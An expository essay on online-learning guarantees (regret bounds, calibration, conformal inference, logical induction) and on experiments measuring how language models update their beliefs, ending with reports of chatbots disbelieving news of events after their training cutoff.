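Researchers in *online learning* study programs that predict outcomes one at a time and see each outcome before predicting the next. They go further than infra-Bayesians by assuming nothing about the real distribution. Their theorems cover every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent designs to make the program predict badly. No program can predict some of these sequences well, so the theorems can't guarantee good predictions. Instead, they limit how much worse a learner does than other predictors, or how far its stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies.

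### Regret and the Bayesian mixture

A learner's *regret* is its cumulative loss minus that of the best member of a fixed comparison class on the same data. Under the logarithmic score, the loss on each outcome is −ln p, measured in *nats*, where p is the probability the learner gave that outcome. A forecast of 1/2 for a coin toss gives a loss of 0.69 nats however the coin lands.

Take the coin learner's mixture ξ again. Each of its forecasts is a ratio of two successive values of ξ, so if we multiply together the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, everything cancels except ξ(x), and its total loss is −ln ξ(x). Since ξ(x) is at least w<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i</sub>(x), the prior of any hypothesis i times the probability it gave the sequence, taking logarithms gives

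$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \mu_i(x) + \ln \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than ln(1/w<sub>i</sub>). With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, on any sequence of any length. Over 10,000 rounds, that is less than 0.001 nats per round.

The proof doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, or even the outcomes to be random. For example, after 50 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, the learner that allows only 0.3 and 0.6 as the chance of heads is nearly certain of 0.6, which is false. Yet its total loss is 72.0 nats, compared with 71.4 for always predicting 0.6 and 69.3 for someone who knows that the coin is fair. Unlike Greaves and Wallace's theorem, the mixture bound supports conditionalizing based on its performance on the actual data, at least when the goal is to predict well rather than to identify the true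 hypothesis.

The bound can also be derived without starting from Bayes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster that keeps a running total of how far it trails each of N experts and picks each forecast so that a combined measure of those shortfalls can't grow, whatever happens. The paper proves that the forecaster's total regret under the logarithmic score is at most ln N. Solving the condition for the forecast gives an average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by the probability each expert gave the past data, which is the Bayesian mixture with equal priors. For squared error, the same method gives a limit of (ln N)/2, or about 3.5 for 1,000 experts. The weights are then proportional to e<sup>−2 × loss</sup>, as in generalized Bayes with a learning rate of 2, but the forecast is no longer simply the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

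These bounds still hold under a kind of feedback that caused problems for the arguments about plans. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) allows for experts who "second-guess" the learner, meaning that their advice depends on its forecast. The dependence has to be continuous, so the result doesn't cover an expert whose advice jumps from 0 to 1 when the learner's forecast passes 1/2.

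The main limitation is that regret compares a predictor only with the best member of its class. Laplace's rule of succession is a Bayesian mixture over every fixed chance of heads. On 100 tosses that alternate between tails and heads, it loses 71.4 nats. Its regret is only 2.1 nats because even the best fixed chance does badly on this sequence. A predictor outside the class that gave a probability of 0.99 to each switch would lose about 1.7 nats in total.

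The set of outcomes must also be fixed in advance. If a thousand predictors divide all their probability among A, B and C, and the fault is in the wiring, each has infinite loss. The mixture does too, so the bound places no useful limit on its loss.

### When the best predictor changes

A single best predictor may be a poor benchmark for a shop whose machines change. Suppose predictor A gives probability 0.9 to whatever happens for 500 rounds while predictor B gives it 0.1, and then they swap. An ordinary mixture multiplies the odds on A by 9 in each of the first 500 rounds, so it needs another 500 rounds to get back to even odds. Over those rounds it loses about 1,100 nats more than a learner that switched at once. The mixture bound still holds, because neither predictor did well overall.

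*Fixed share*, a method from Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth, deals with this by redistributing a small share s of the total weight after every update:

$$w_i^{\text{next}} = (1-s)\, w_i^{\text{updated}} + \frac{s}{N}$$

With two predictors and s = 0.01, B's weight never falls below 0.005. Three rounds after the swap, it is above 0.8.

This looks like a departure from Bayes' rule, but it is conditionalization on a larger set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is now a whole schedule, such as "A for 500 rounds, then B". In each round, the prior keeps the current predictor with probability 1 − s and otherwise picks one at random, possibly the same one again. Since the learner is a mixture of schedules, the same proof applies. Its regret relative to any schedule with k switches in T rounds is at most

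$$\ln N + k \ln\frac{N}{s} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-s}$$

For 1,000 predictors, 1,000 rounds, three switches and s = 0.003, this comes to 6.9 + 38.2 + 3.0, or about 48 nats. Each switch adds nearly 13 nats, partly because the learner has to find the new predictor among a thousand. The designer also has to choose s, which means guessing how often the best predictor will change. Fixed share can only switch to a predictor already in the pool.

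### Can a forecaster always be calibrated?

A predictor is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Unlike regret, calibration doesn't compare the predictor with others.

Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian who sees each outcome before making the next forecast is certain of being calibrated in the long run. Under the forecaster's own credences, the expected gap between each outcome and its forecast is zero, so the gaps should average out. If such a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 on a thousand occasions, they expect about 700 of the events to happen, with a standard deviation of 14.5, and put the chance of 650 or fewer at about 3 in 10,000.

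However, this certainty comes entirely from the prior. The coin learner that has become sure of 0.6 is also sure that about 60% of future flips will land heads, but only about half will. Dawid's theorem therefore describes what a Bayesian expects, and gives an outsider no reason to expect the same. This certainty also makes it hard for a Bayesian to learn from a bad record, because the Bayesian has to treat its miscalibration as a fluke unless its prior includes a hypothesis that explains it.

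David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In Putnam's construction, for example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is 1/2 or less, so events the forecaster considered unlikely always happen and those it considered likely never do.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomize. The opponent may know the program but must fix the outcome before seeing the random choice. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The opponent can't make the event happen after every 0.49 and not happen after every 0.51, because it doesn't know which forecast is coming. In the long run, the event has nearly the same frequency after both forecasts. If that frequency rises to 0.8, the forecaster raises its forecasts too.

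In Perdomo and Recht's version, the program first calculates a precise forecast and then rounds it at random to a nearby point on a grid. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 should become 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89. (The paper prints these two probabilities the wrong way round.) With a suitable grid, the total calibration error after T rounds grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average error shrinks to zero, but this takes a lot of data. For a million forecasts and a grid of 100 steps, their bound allows a discrepancy of more than 20,000 events at each grid point. It therefore places no limit on the error at a point that the forecaster uses only 10,000 times, and forecasts about unusual inputs may well fall at such points.

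### Forecasts that correct past errors

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced *defensive forecasting* in 2005 as a general way to obtain such guarantees. In its simplest form, the goal is for the average forecast to match the overall frequency of the event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let p be the forecast, and let S be the sum of all past errors y − p. The next round changes S² to

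$$S^2 + 2S(y-p) + (y-p)^2$$

The forecaster can keep the middle term from being positive, whatever y turns out to be, by forecasting 0 when S is negative and 1 otherwise. S² then grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds the average forecast is within 1/√T of the observed frequency.

This forecaster starts with 0 and then repeats the last outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that the gap between its average forecast and the average outcome after T rounds is at most 1/T. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, the two averages still nearly match, but every forecast after the first is wrong by as much as possible.

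Calibration is a more demanding goal and needs a better summary of past errors. The program can weight each past error by how close the forecast made at the time was to a candidate forecast p, which gives a function S(p). It forecasts 1 if S(1) isn't negative and 0 if S(0) isn't positive. Otherwise, S(p) is zero for some p between 0 and 1, and the program forecasts such a p.

This procedure uses no randomness, but it is consistent with Oakes's result because it achieves a weaker property, *smooth calibration*, that groups nearby forecasts together. Against the opponent in Oakes's construction, a program might output 0.4999 before events that happen and 0.5001 before events that don't. Exact calibration treats these as two separate failures, while smooth calibration in effect pools them into forecasts of about 0.5, and half of the events happened.

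The method also lets a designer combine two goals by adding their functions, which produces a single forecaster that is, for example, both smoothly calibrated and competitive with the best linear predictor. These methods also lose little when the data are well behaved. Perdomo and Recht prove that if the examples come independently from one fixed source, a low-regret learner can be turned into an ordinary trained predictor whose expected excess error over the best of N candidates is at most about (ln N)/n after n examples. They add that no method can guarantee a better rate.

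But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose the assistant has to say whether part A is at fault. Half the machines have a hot casing, and A is at fault in 90% of those but only 10% of the others. A forecaster that says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that says 0.9 for hot casings and 0.1 for cool ones. Their average Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.09. Only the second forecaster helps a mechanic decide which machines to open. Calibration lets people read the forecasts as frequencies, but it has to come with a measure of how well the forecasts separate one case from another.

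### Adjusting prediction sets after each miss

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of answers instead of a probability. Suppose the assistant estimates that a repair will take 4 hours, and 90% of its past estimates were within 1.5 hours of the true time. It then reports an interval of 2.5 to 5.5 hours. This interval has about a 90% chance of containing the true time if the new case and the past ones are *exchangeable*, meaning their order doesn't affect their joint probability. The guarantee doesn't apply to a repair on a new kind of machine, because that case isn't exchangeable with the past ones.

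Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and adjust the intervals by their record. The target miss rate is α. The program builds each set as though its target were a working value α<sub>t</sub>, and then updates that value:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. In their experiments, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.005. A miss then lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

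For any sequence of data, they prove that

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof depends on α<sub>t</sub> staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If α<sub>t</sub> drops below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the program can't miss and α<sub>t</sub> rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the program must miss and α<sub>t</sub> falls. Because α<sub>t</sub> stays within these bounds, its increases after hits and decreases after misses must nearly cancel.

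With α<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. After 1,000 rounds, it guarantees only that the miss rate is below about 28%. After 10,000 rounds, it guarantees a rate between 8.2% and 11.8%. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between very narrow and very wide.

The method did well on real data. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and compared adaptive sets with sets that kept α<sub>t</sub> at 0.1. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, among them the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over roughly two-year windows, the adaptive version's coverage varied around 90% no more than would be expected by chance, and it also did well on the other eight stocks. They also simulated the 2020 US election night by predicting votes in about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. The fixed sets' coverage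 dropped sharply when the results moved from one time zone to the next, while the adaptive sets' coverage stayed near 90%.

Those results depend on how error is measured as well as on the update step. When Gibbs and Candès measured the volatility errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility, the adaptive method's coverage varied much more. The method also needs the true answer after every prediction, but a repair shop often learns the cause of a fault weeks later, if at all. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers as an open problem.

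Average coverage can also hide complete failure on new cases. If 5% of inputs are of a new kind and the assistant misses all of them, it can still reach 90% coverage overall by missing only 5.3% of the familiar ones. Suppose instead that every input from some date on is of the new kind, the true answer is always outside any finite interval the assistant gives, and the assistant never refreshes its list of past errors. Starting from α<sub>t</sub> = 0.1, it misses 23 times in a row before α<sub>t</sub> falls below 0. After that, for each further miss it gives roughly nine sets that contain every possible answer, which yields 90% coverage but no useful information.

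Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example of a forecaster that ignores the data. It can get 90% coverage by setting its upper limit to infinity nine times out of ten and to minus infinity the rest of the time.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Other work strengthens it in two ways. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes the step size as the data arrive, so the sets can react faster after a sudden change. Other methods aim for correct coverage within particular groups of cases. Perdomo and Recht do this with a program that chooses at random between two nearly equal limits, assuming that the outcomes aren't too concentrated around any single value. A forecaster that alternates between infinity and minus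 infinity can't achieve correct coverage within groups. But the designer has to specify the groups in advance, so photographs of burnt parts, for example, have no guarantee of their own until someone thinks to make them a group. Even then, the error within a group shrinks only as cases accumulate in it.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

So far, the learner has changed its forecasts only when an outcome arrived, but it can also learn by thinking. Suppose the assistant has a complete wiring diagram but hasn't worked out whether a short circuit at a certain point would produce the readings. Working it out should change its credences, although it observes nothing new. Conditionalization can't represent this, because a coherent prior already gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the learner is certain of.

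*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a market. For every sentence in a formal language, the learner posts a price between 0 and 1 for a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices change from day to day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares at those prices. The learner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time doesn't explode as the days go by.

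This criterion is a weaker form of the usual betting arguments, which require that no set of bets guarantee the learner a loss, because it considers only strategies that someone could feasibly compute. It still has strong consequences. Suppose the inductor kept charging 0.20 for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for larger and larger n. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader could sell these shares forever at an average profit of 0.10 each. The inductor's price must therefore approach 0.10, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general argument that if the prices don't come to reflect a pattern that a program can identify efficiently, a trader can use that pattern to exploit them.

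Garrabrant and colleagues build an inductor by combining the traders on an ever longer list into one large trader and setting prices at which it makes no trades. Such prices exist for any trader. This resembles the game in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, where a sceptic announces a bet against the forecaster before each forecast, and the forecaster can always choose probabilities that keep the sceptic's capital from growing.

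Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that it wastes computing resources and that its properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear.

### Does logical induction support non-Bayesian updates?

Abram Demski, who works on logical induction, thinks it supports *radical probabilism*, Richard Jeffrey's view that conditionalization is just one of many legitimate ways to learn. He points to how an inductor sets its new prices. If only 80% of the sentences priced at 0.90 turn out true, a trader can profit by selling them, which pushes such prices down. Other traders push in other directions, and the inductor computes prices at which all the pressures balance. It never takes a proposition as evidence and looks up how probable each hypothesis made it. Several sets of prices may also balance the same pressures,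 so even a full list of the pressures wouldn't determine the new credences.

One critic objected that a Bayesian can handle most of Jeffrey's examples by choosing the evidence more carefully. If a neighbour phones to say that your burglar alarm may have gone off, you can conditionalize on the phone call. Demski accepts this and agrees that reading Jeffrey this way may be more practical for working Bayesians. But he thinks the same move achieves little in logical induction, because one would have to calculate the new prices first and then invent a proposition that leads to them. Superconditioning has the same weakness. The critic conceded that logical induction is different in this respect.

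The critic also argued that conditionalization gives the best predictions for a learner with enough computing power. Demski replied that this is true only if the learner gets all its information by becoming certain of propositions, and that a learner can also improve its prior by thinking. He grants that Solomonoff's mixture does almost as well as any computable predictor under the logarithmic score, even when none of its hypotheses is true. But he objects that it may still be badly calibrated, which he regards as a failure of rationality in itself.

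Demski and the critic also disagreed about the coin learner whose credences never settle because its two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The critic doubted that this matters, since with the slightest asymmetry the learner would eventually settle on one hypothesis. Demski answered that an adversary could keep the credences swinging, and that such swings also occur in ordinary mathematical reasoning with no adversary.

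Logical induction does not protect a learner from a more powerful bookmaker that simulates it and finds a way to exploit it. The logical induction criterion covers only traders that can run in polynomial time.

Demski seems right that learning by thinking doesn't fit the standard rule, but his case is weaker for a stream of sensor readings. A Bayesian mixture has a definite limit on its regret at every moment, and fixed share extends this to changing conditions, whereas a logical inductor's guarantees may take too long to apply to be useful in practice. A designer could reasonably use a mixture for the readings and handle the results of long calculations separately.

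### The first input of a new kind

Suppose the assistant has handled 1,000 familiar inputs and then receives its first report of a burning smell. The table uses the numbers from the examples above to show what each guarantee implies about how the assistant handles that report.

| Standard | What it guarantees for the new input |
|---|---|
| Regret of a mixture of 1,000 predictors | The total loss, including this input, is within 6.9 nats of the best single predictor's total |
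| Fixed share with s = 0.003 | The total loss is within about 23 nats of a schedule that switches to the right specialist for this input |
| Calibration | Nothing about this forecast, which barely affects the long-run frequencies |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing about whether the set contains the answer; a miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045 |
| Logical induction | Nothing by any particular date |

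Only the regret bounds limit the loss on a single input, and they still allow a large one. Suppose the burning smell had come first, when the predictors still had equal weights. If one of them gave the true outcome a probability of 0.5 and the other 999 gave it one in a million, the mixture would give it about 0.0005. The mixture would lose 7.6 nats on that input, compared with 0.7 for the predictor that gave it 0.5, and that difference is essentially all the regret the bound allows for the whole sequence. If none of the predictors gave the outcome a reasonable probability, the bound would not rule out an even larger loss.

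A designer can limit the loss on any single input by making 1% of every forecast a uniform distribution over all the listed outcomes. This adds at most about 0.01 nats of loss per round. With 1,000 possible outcomes, the assistant then gives each one a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, so it can't lose more than about 11.5 nats on a single input. The assistant still can't interpret a burning smell, and the bound holds only if the true outcome is on the list.

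## How language models update in experiments

The guarantees for online learners apply to programs with an explicit update rule and probabilities that an engineer can inspect. A language model has neither, because it learns how to respond to new text during training. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what its credences are and how evidence changes them.

### Reading a credence off a model

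The most direct way to measure a language model's credences is to use its token probabilities. If the diagnostic assistant is a language model, an engineer can give it the words "The faulty part is" and read the probabilities of the next token. Suppose A gets 0.30, B and C get 0.15 each, and the rest goes to words like "probably". Dividing each part's probability by their total, 0.60, gives credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The engineer can also ask the model to state its credence as a number. A third method is to train a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact from the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

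These methods can give different results because they measure different things. A token probability depends on the wording as well as the claim, so if a part has three common names, its probability is split among those names. A stated number is itself text the model generates. A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with stated beliefs in three games with hidden information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a version of poker, a repeated two-action game against an opponent with an unknown strategy, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues and try to spot the one who doesn't know the secret word. In four of five tests, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models' statements did. The exception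 was the secret word, which required a cruder readout.

But the models made poor use of this information. In the two-action game, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A probe alone is therefore not enough to predict what a system will do.

### The martingale test

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this *in-context learning* is implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, the examples shift the probabilities the model assigns to hidden concepts that could have produced the text, and its predictions average over those concepts, weighted by their probabilities.

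If the order of the examples doesn't matter, this account implies that a model's forecasts should not drift on average when it continues the sequence by itself, because its own outputs contain no new evidence. This is called the martingale property. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested for this property in 2024 on artificial data, such as simulated coin tosses. They found violations and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

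A model can fail this test even though its probabilities over strings always satisfy one version of the averaging rule. Its present probability for its second answer equals the average of the probabilities it will give after its first. The model fails the test when its first and second answers have different distributions. If it gives A a probability of 0.6 as its first answer and 0.7 as its second, those numbers are consistent as predictions of text, but they can't both be its credence that A is the cause.

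Passing the test doesn't show much either, since a model that picks its first answer at random and then repeats it forever would pass.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given separately. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift also reduced it, without making the model less accurate.

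Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Their procedure also gives the model no evidence about the question, so its probability for a wrong answer could settle at 0.9. The result is evidence about whether a model has a definite credence to update, but not about whether it updates well.

### Comparing the update with the evidence

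A different measure looks at what happens when evidence does arrive. For rival claims c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation, over many cases, between the observed change in a model's log odds and the change that the evidence warrants. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coefficient and calculated both changes from token probabilities. In one case, the claims are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". A model's design does not force the two changes to agree, because a text that names Austen before the evidence and a text that names her after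 it are different strings.

Over 6,460 cases, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. But every model updated too little. The best slope in the published comparison was 0.48, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 3. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall. They tested only pre-trained models, so the results may not hold for chat assistants.

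A model can have a high correlation coefficient and still update badly. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that always made exactly half the warranted change would score a perfect 1. The warranted change is also calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a model that wrongly associates social observers with Shakespeare and shifts its credence to match is updating coherently from a mistaken assumption.

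Sobotka and colleagues removed that second weakness by calculating the warranted change from the rules of the game. For example, if one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and the other type 40%, each A should double the odds on the first type. The models' internal beliefs met this standard fairly well at first, then got worse. The coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of the other two games. For Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action game, the slope fell from near 1, so later moves counted for too little. Stated beliefs were less coherent from the start and also got worse, so the probes probably don't fully explain the decline.

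Llama's memory of past moves was also uneven. In round 15, a probe quickly learned to decode the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's activations, but took longest to learn to decode the middle ones. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between. A repair assistant with the same weakness might neglect a reading taken halfway through a long diagnosis.

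### Working out a posterior

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first checked whether models' stated probabilities left them open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. They asked the models about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to a score of at least 95%, but only 0.25 to a score of at least 90%. A bookmaker can sell the model a bet that pays 1 if the film reaches 95% for 0.30, buy from it a bet that pays 1 if the film reaches 90% for 0.25, and keep at least 0.05 whatever the score.

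When Filbry and colleagues put related questions in separate chats, the models failed to follow the probability rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. The models can evidently apply the rules when the chat contains their earlier answers. But two mechanics who consult the same assistant separately may get inconsistent probabilities.

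Filbry and colleagues then used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the models' posteriors were from those of an ideal Bayesian with the same evidence. This measure heavily penalizes ruling out a live possibility. If the ideal credences are 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.51 for stating 0.9 and 0.1, but about 6.2 for stating 1 and 0 (the researchers replaced zeros with one in a million to keep the penalty finite).

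One test was the game of Twenty Questions, with animals as the hypotheses. In the other, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify an invented protein from a list of eight by choosing among six experiments. Five open models answered without reasoning first, and all of them diverged substantially from Bayesian updating after a few observations. The probability they assigned to the right answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

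Models did much better when they could reason before answering. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their divergence was close to zero, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal learner. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior. Models identified the need for a simulation, but they couldn't run one, so they made up its results or used poor approximations. Once Gemini-2.5-Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal posterior.

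So models with reasoning and tools can now do the arithmetic of conditionalization well. But ProteinWorld gives the model the prior, the full list of hypotheses and the probability of every result under each one, which a designer lacks when the evidence is unanticipated. Twenty Questions is a little closer to that problem, because the model revises its list of animals after each question. It judges each animal against all the answers so far, much as the hybrid open-minded Bayesian tests a new hypothesis on old evidence. But the "ideal" posterior in that game comes from the model's own judgments of how well each animal fits each answer, so a model that classed whales as fish could still score perfectly.

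### Training a model to update

If models without reasoning update badly, training might help. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then sees which flight the user preferred. The user weighs price, duration, number of stops and departure time in a fixed way that the model has to infer.

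Researchers compared two copies of Gemma-2 9B that an earlier team had trained, one on the user's true choices and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. The copy trained on the recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true choices 69%. The original model agreed with it close to a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

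The Bayesian's recommendations make better training data than the true choices, even though they are less accurate. This is probably because the true choice often depends on preferences the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so training on it rewards answers that the evidence didn't support. The Bayesian's recommendation shows what a learner should conclude from the evidence so far.

Probes also recovered the ideal assistant's beliefs more accurately from the Bayesian-trained copy. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted that copy's beliefs into the other copy, the other copy improved but didn't match it, so the two also differ in how they turn beliefs into recommendations. Even in the Bayesian-trained copy, changing the beliefs only partly changed the recommendations.

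To use this method, a designer must already have a Bayesian model that can generate the training answers. The repair shop could build one for familiar faults from its records, but the ideal assistant would have no basis for a recommendation either when the evidence is of a kind that nobody listed.

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

All these measures are of a credence or a single change in it, but two learners with the same credence can respond very differently to new evidence. By Laplace's rule, someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty both give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first raises it to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51.

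Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction a belief's *content* and the number of observations it is worth its *weight*. To measure weight, they give a model evidence in which a proportion π of tosses are heads, add m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fit the resulting prediction with

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

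Here a is the influence of the old evidence, S is the influence of the new evidence, and c is a constant. For an ideal Bayesian learner, w equals the number of old observations, whether it saw them one by one or read a summary such as "40 heads and 24 tails".

The nine open models tested, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not behave this way. Depending on the model, a list of 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations, and a summary of the same tosses counted as 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest, and it counted the summary as only 9 observations.

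These errors matter for assistants that compress old conversations into notes. Suppose a note records that part A was at fault in 40 of 64 repairs, and A is then at fault in 4 of the next 16. The assistant's estimate of how often A is at fault should be about 0.55. If it treats the note as evidence from only 9 repairs, its estimate will be about 0.39, and if it treats the note as evidence from 151, about 0.59. Since the assistant can give the note too little or too much weight, no constant correction will fix the error.

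Small details of presentation also changed how much weight new tosses received. When a source had told Llama-3.1-8B the coin's rate, new tosses did not change its estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred. When asked instead for the probability of heads on the next toss, which has the same Bayesian answer, it gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 observations. When Li and colleagues continued the original list with sixteen new tosses on the same line, instead of starting a new one, Llama's next-toss probabilities did not respond to them.

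The results also depended on how the model's belief was measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, next-token probabilities followed a list of tosses but barely changed with a stated rate, while the model's stated estimates followed the rate but barely changed with the tosses. An engineer who used only one of these methods would conclude that the model had missed some of its evidence.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of their evidence, and instead work out how firmly to hold a belief by rereading the text each time. Two findings support this. First, when three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. Second, the researchers changed models' beliefs using *steering vectors*, numbers added to a network's activations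 to change its answer, which left no supporting text for the models to reread. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the effect of adding a vector once lasted through an irrelevant passage about a library, but sixteen new tosses nearly erased it. However, a newer Qwen model with a different architecture kept the steered belief about as well as one based on real tosses.

Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a weight near 64 to coin tosses whether they were summarized or listed, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list. Coin tosses are about the simplest kind of evidence, so these results don't show how any of the models would weigh a mechanic's note.

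### Events after the training cutoff

Language models encounter real unanticipated evidence every day, because the world keeps changing after their *training cutoff*, the date at which their training data end. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model insisted that the year was still 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it dismissed them as fabricated. It had no internet connection at first. Once it had live information, it accepted the date and apologized, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

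On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that *WIRED* asked about it that morning, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Gemini got it right.

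The Tow Center for Digital Journalism concluded in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) that ChatGPT's error came from the software's decision about when to search, rather than the training cutoff, which *WIRED* had blamed. When the center's researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in the meantime. If the center is right, ChatGPT failed to collect evidence, unlike the model in Karpathy's episode, which had evidence and rejected it.

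A model can also answer correctly after misjudging the evidence. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* collects examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3.0 Pro found accurate news and, in its reasoning, treated it as satire, a simulation or a test. It nearly always gave a reasonable answer anyway, so a test that scored only the answers would have missed this behaviour. The examples come from one user, so they don't show how common it is.

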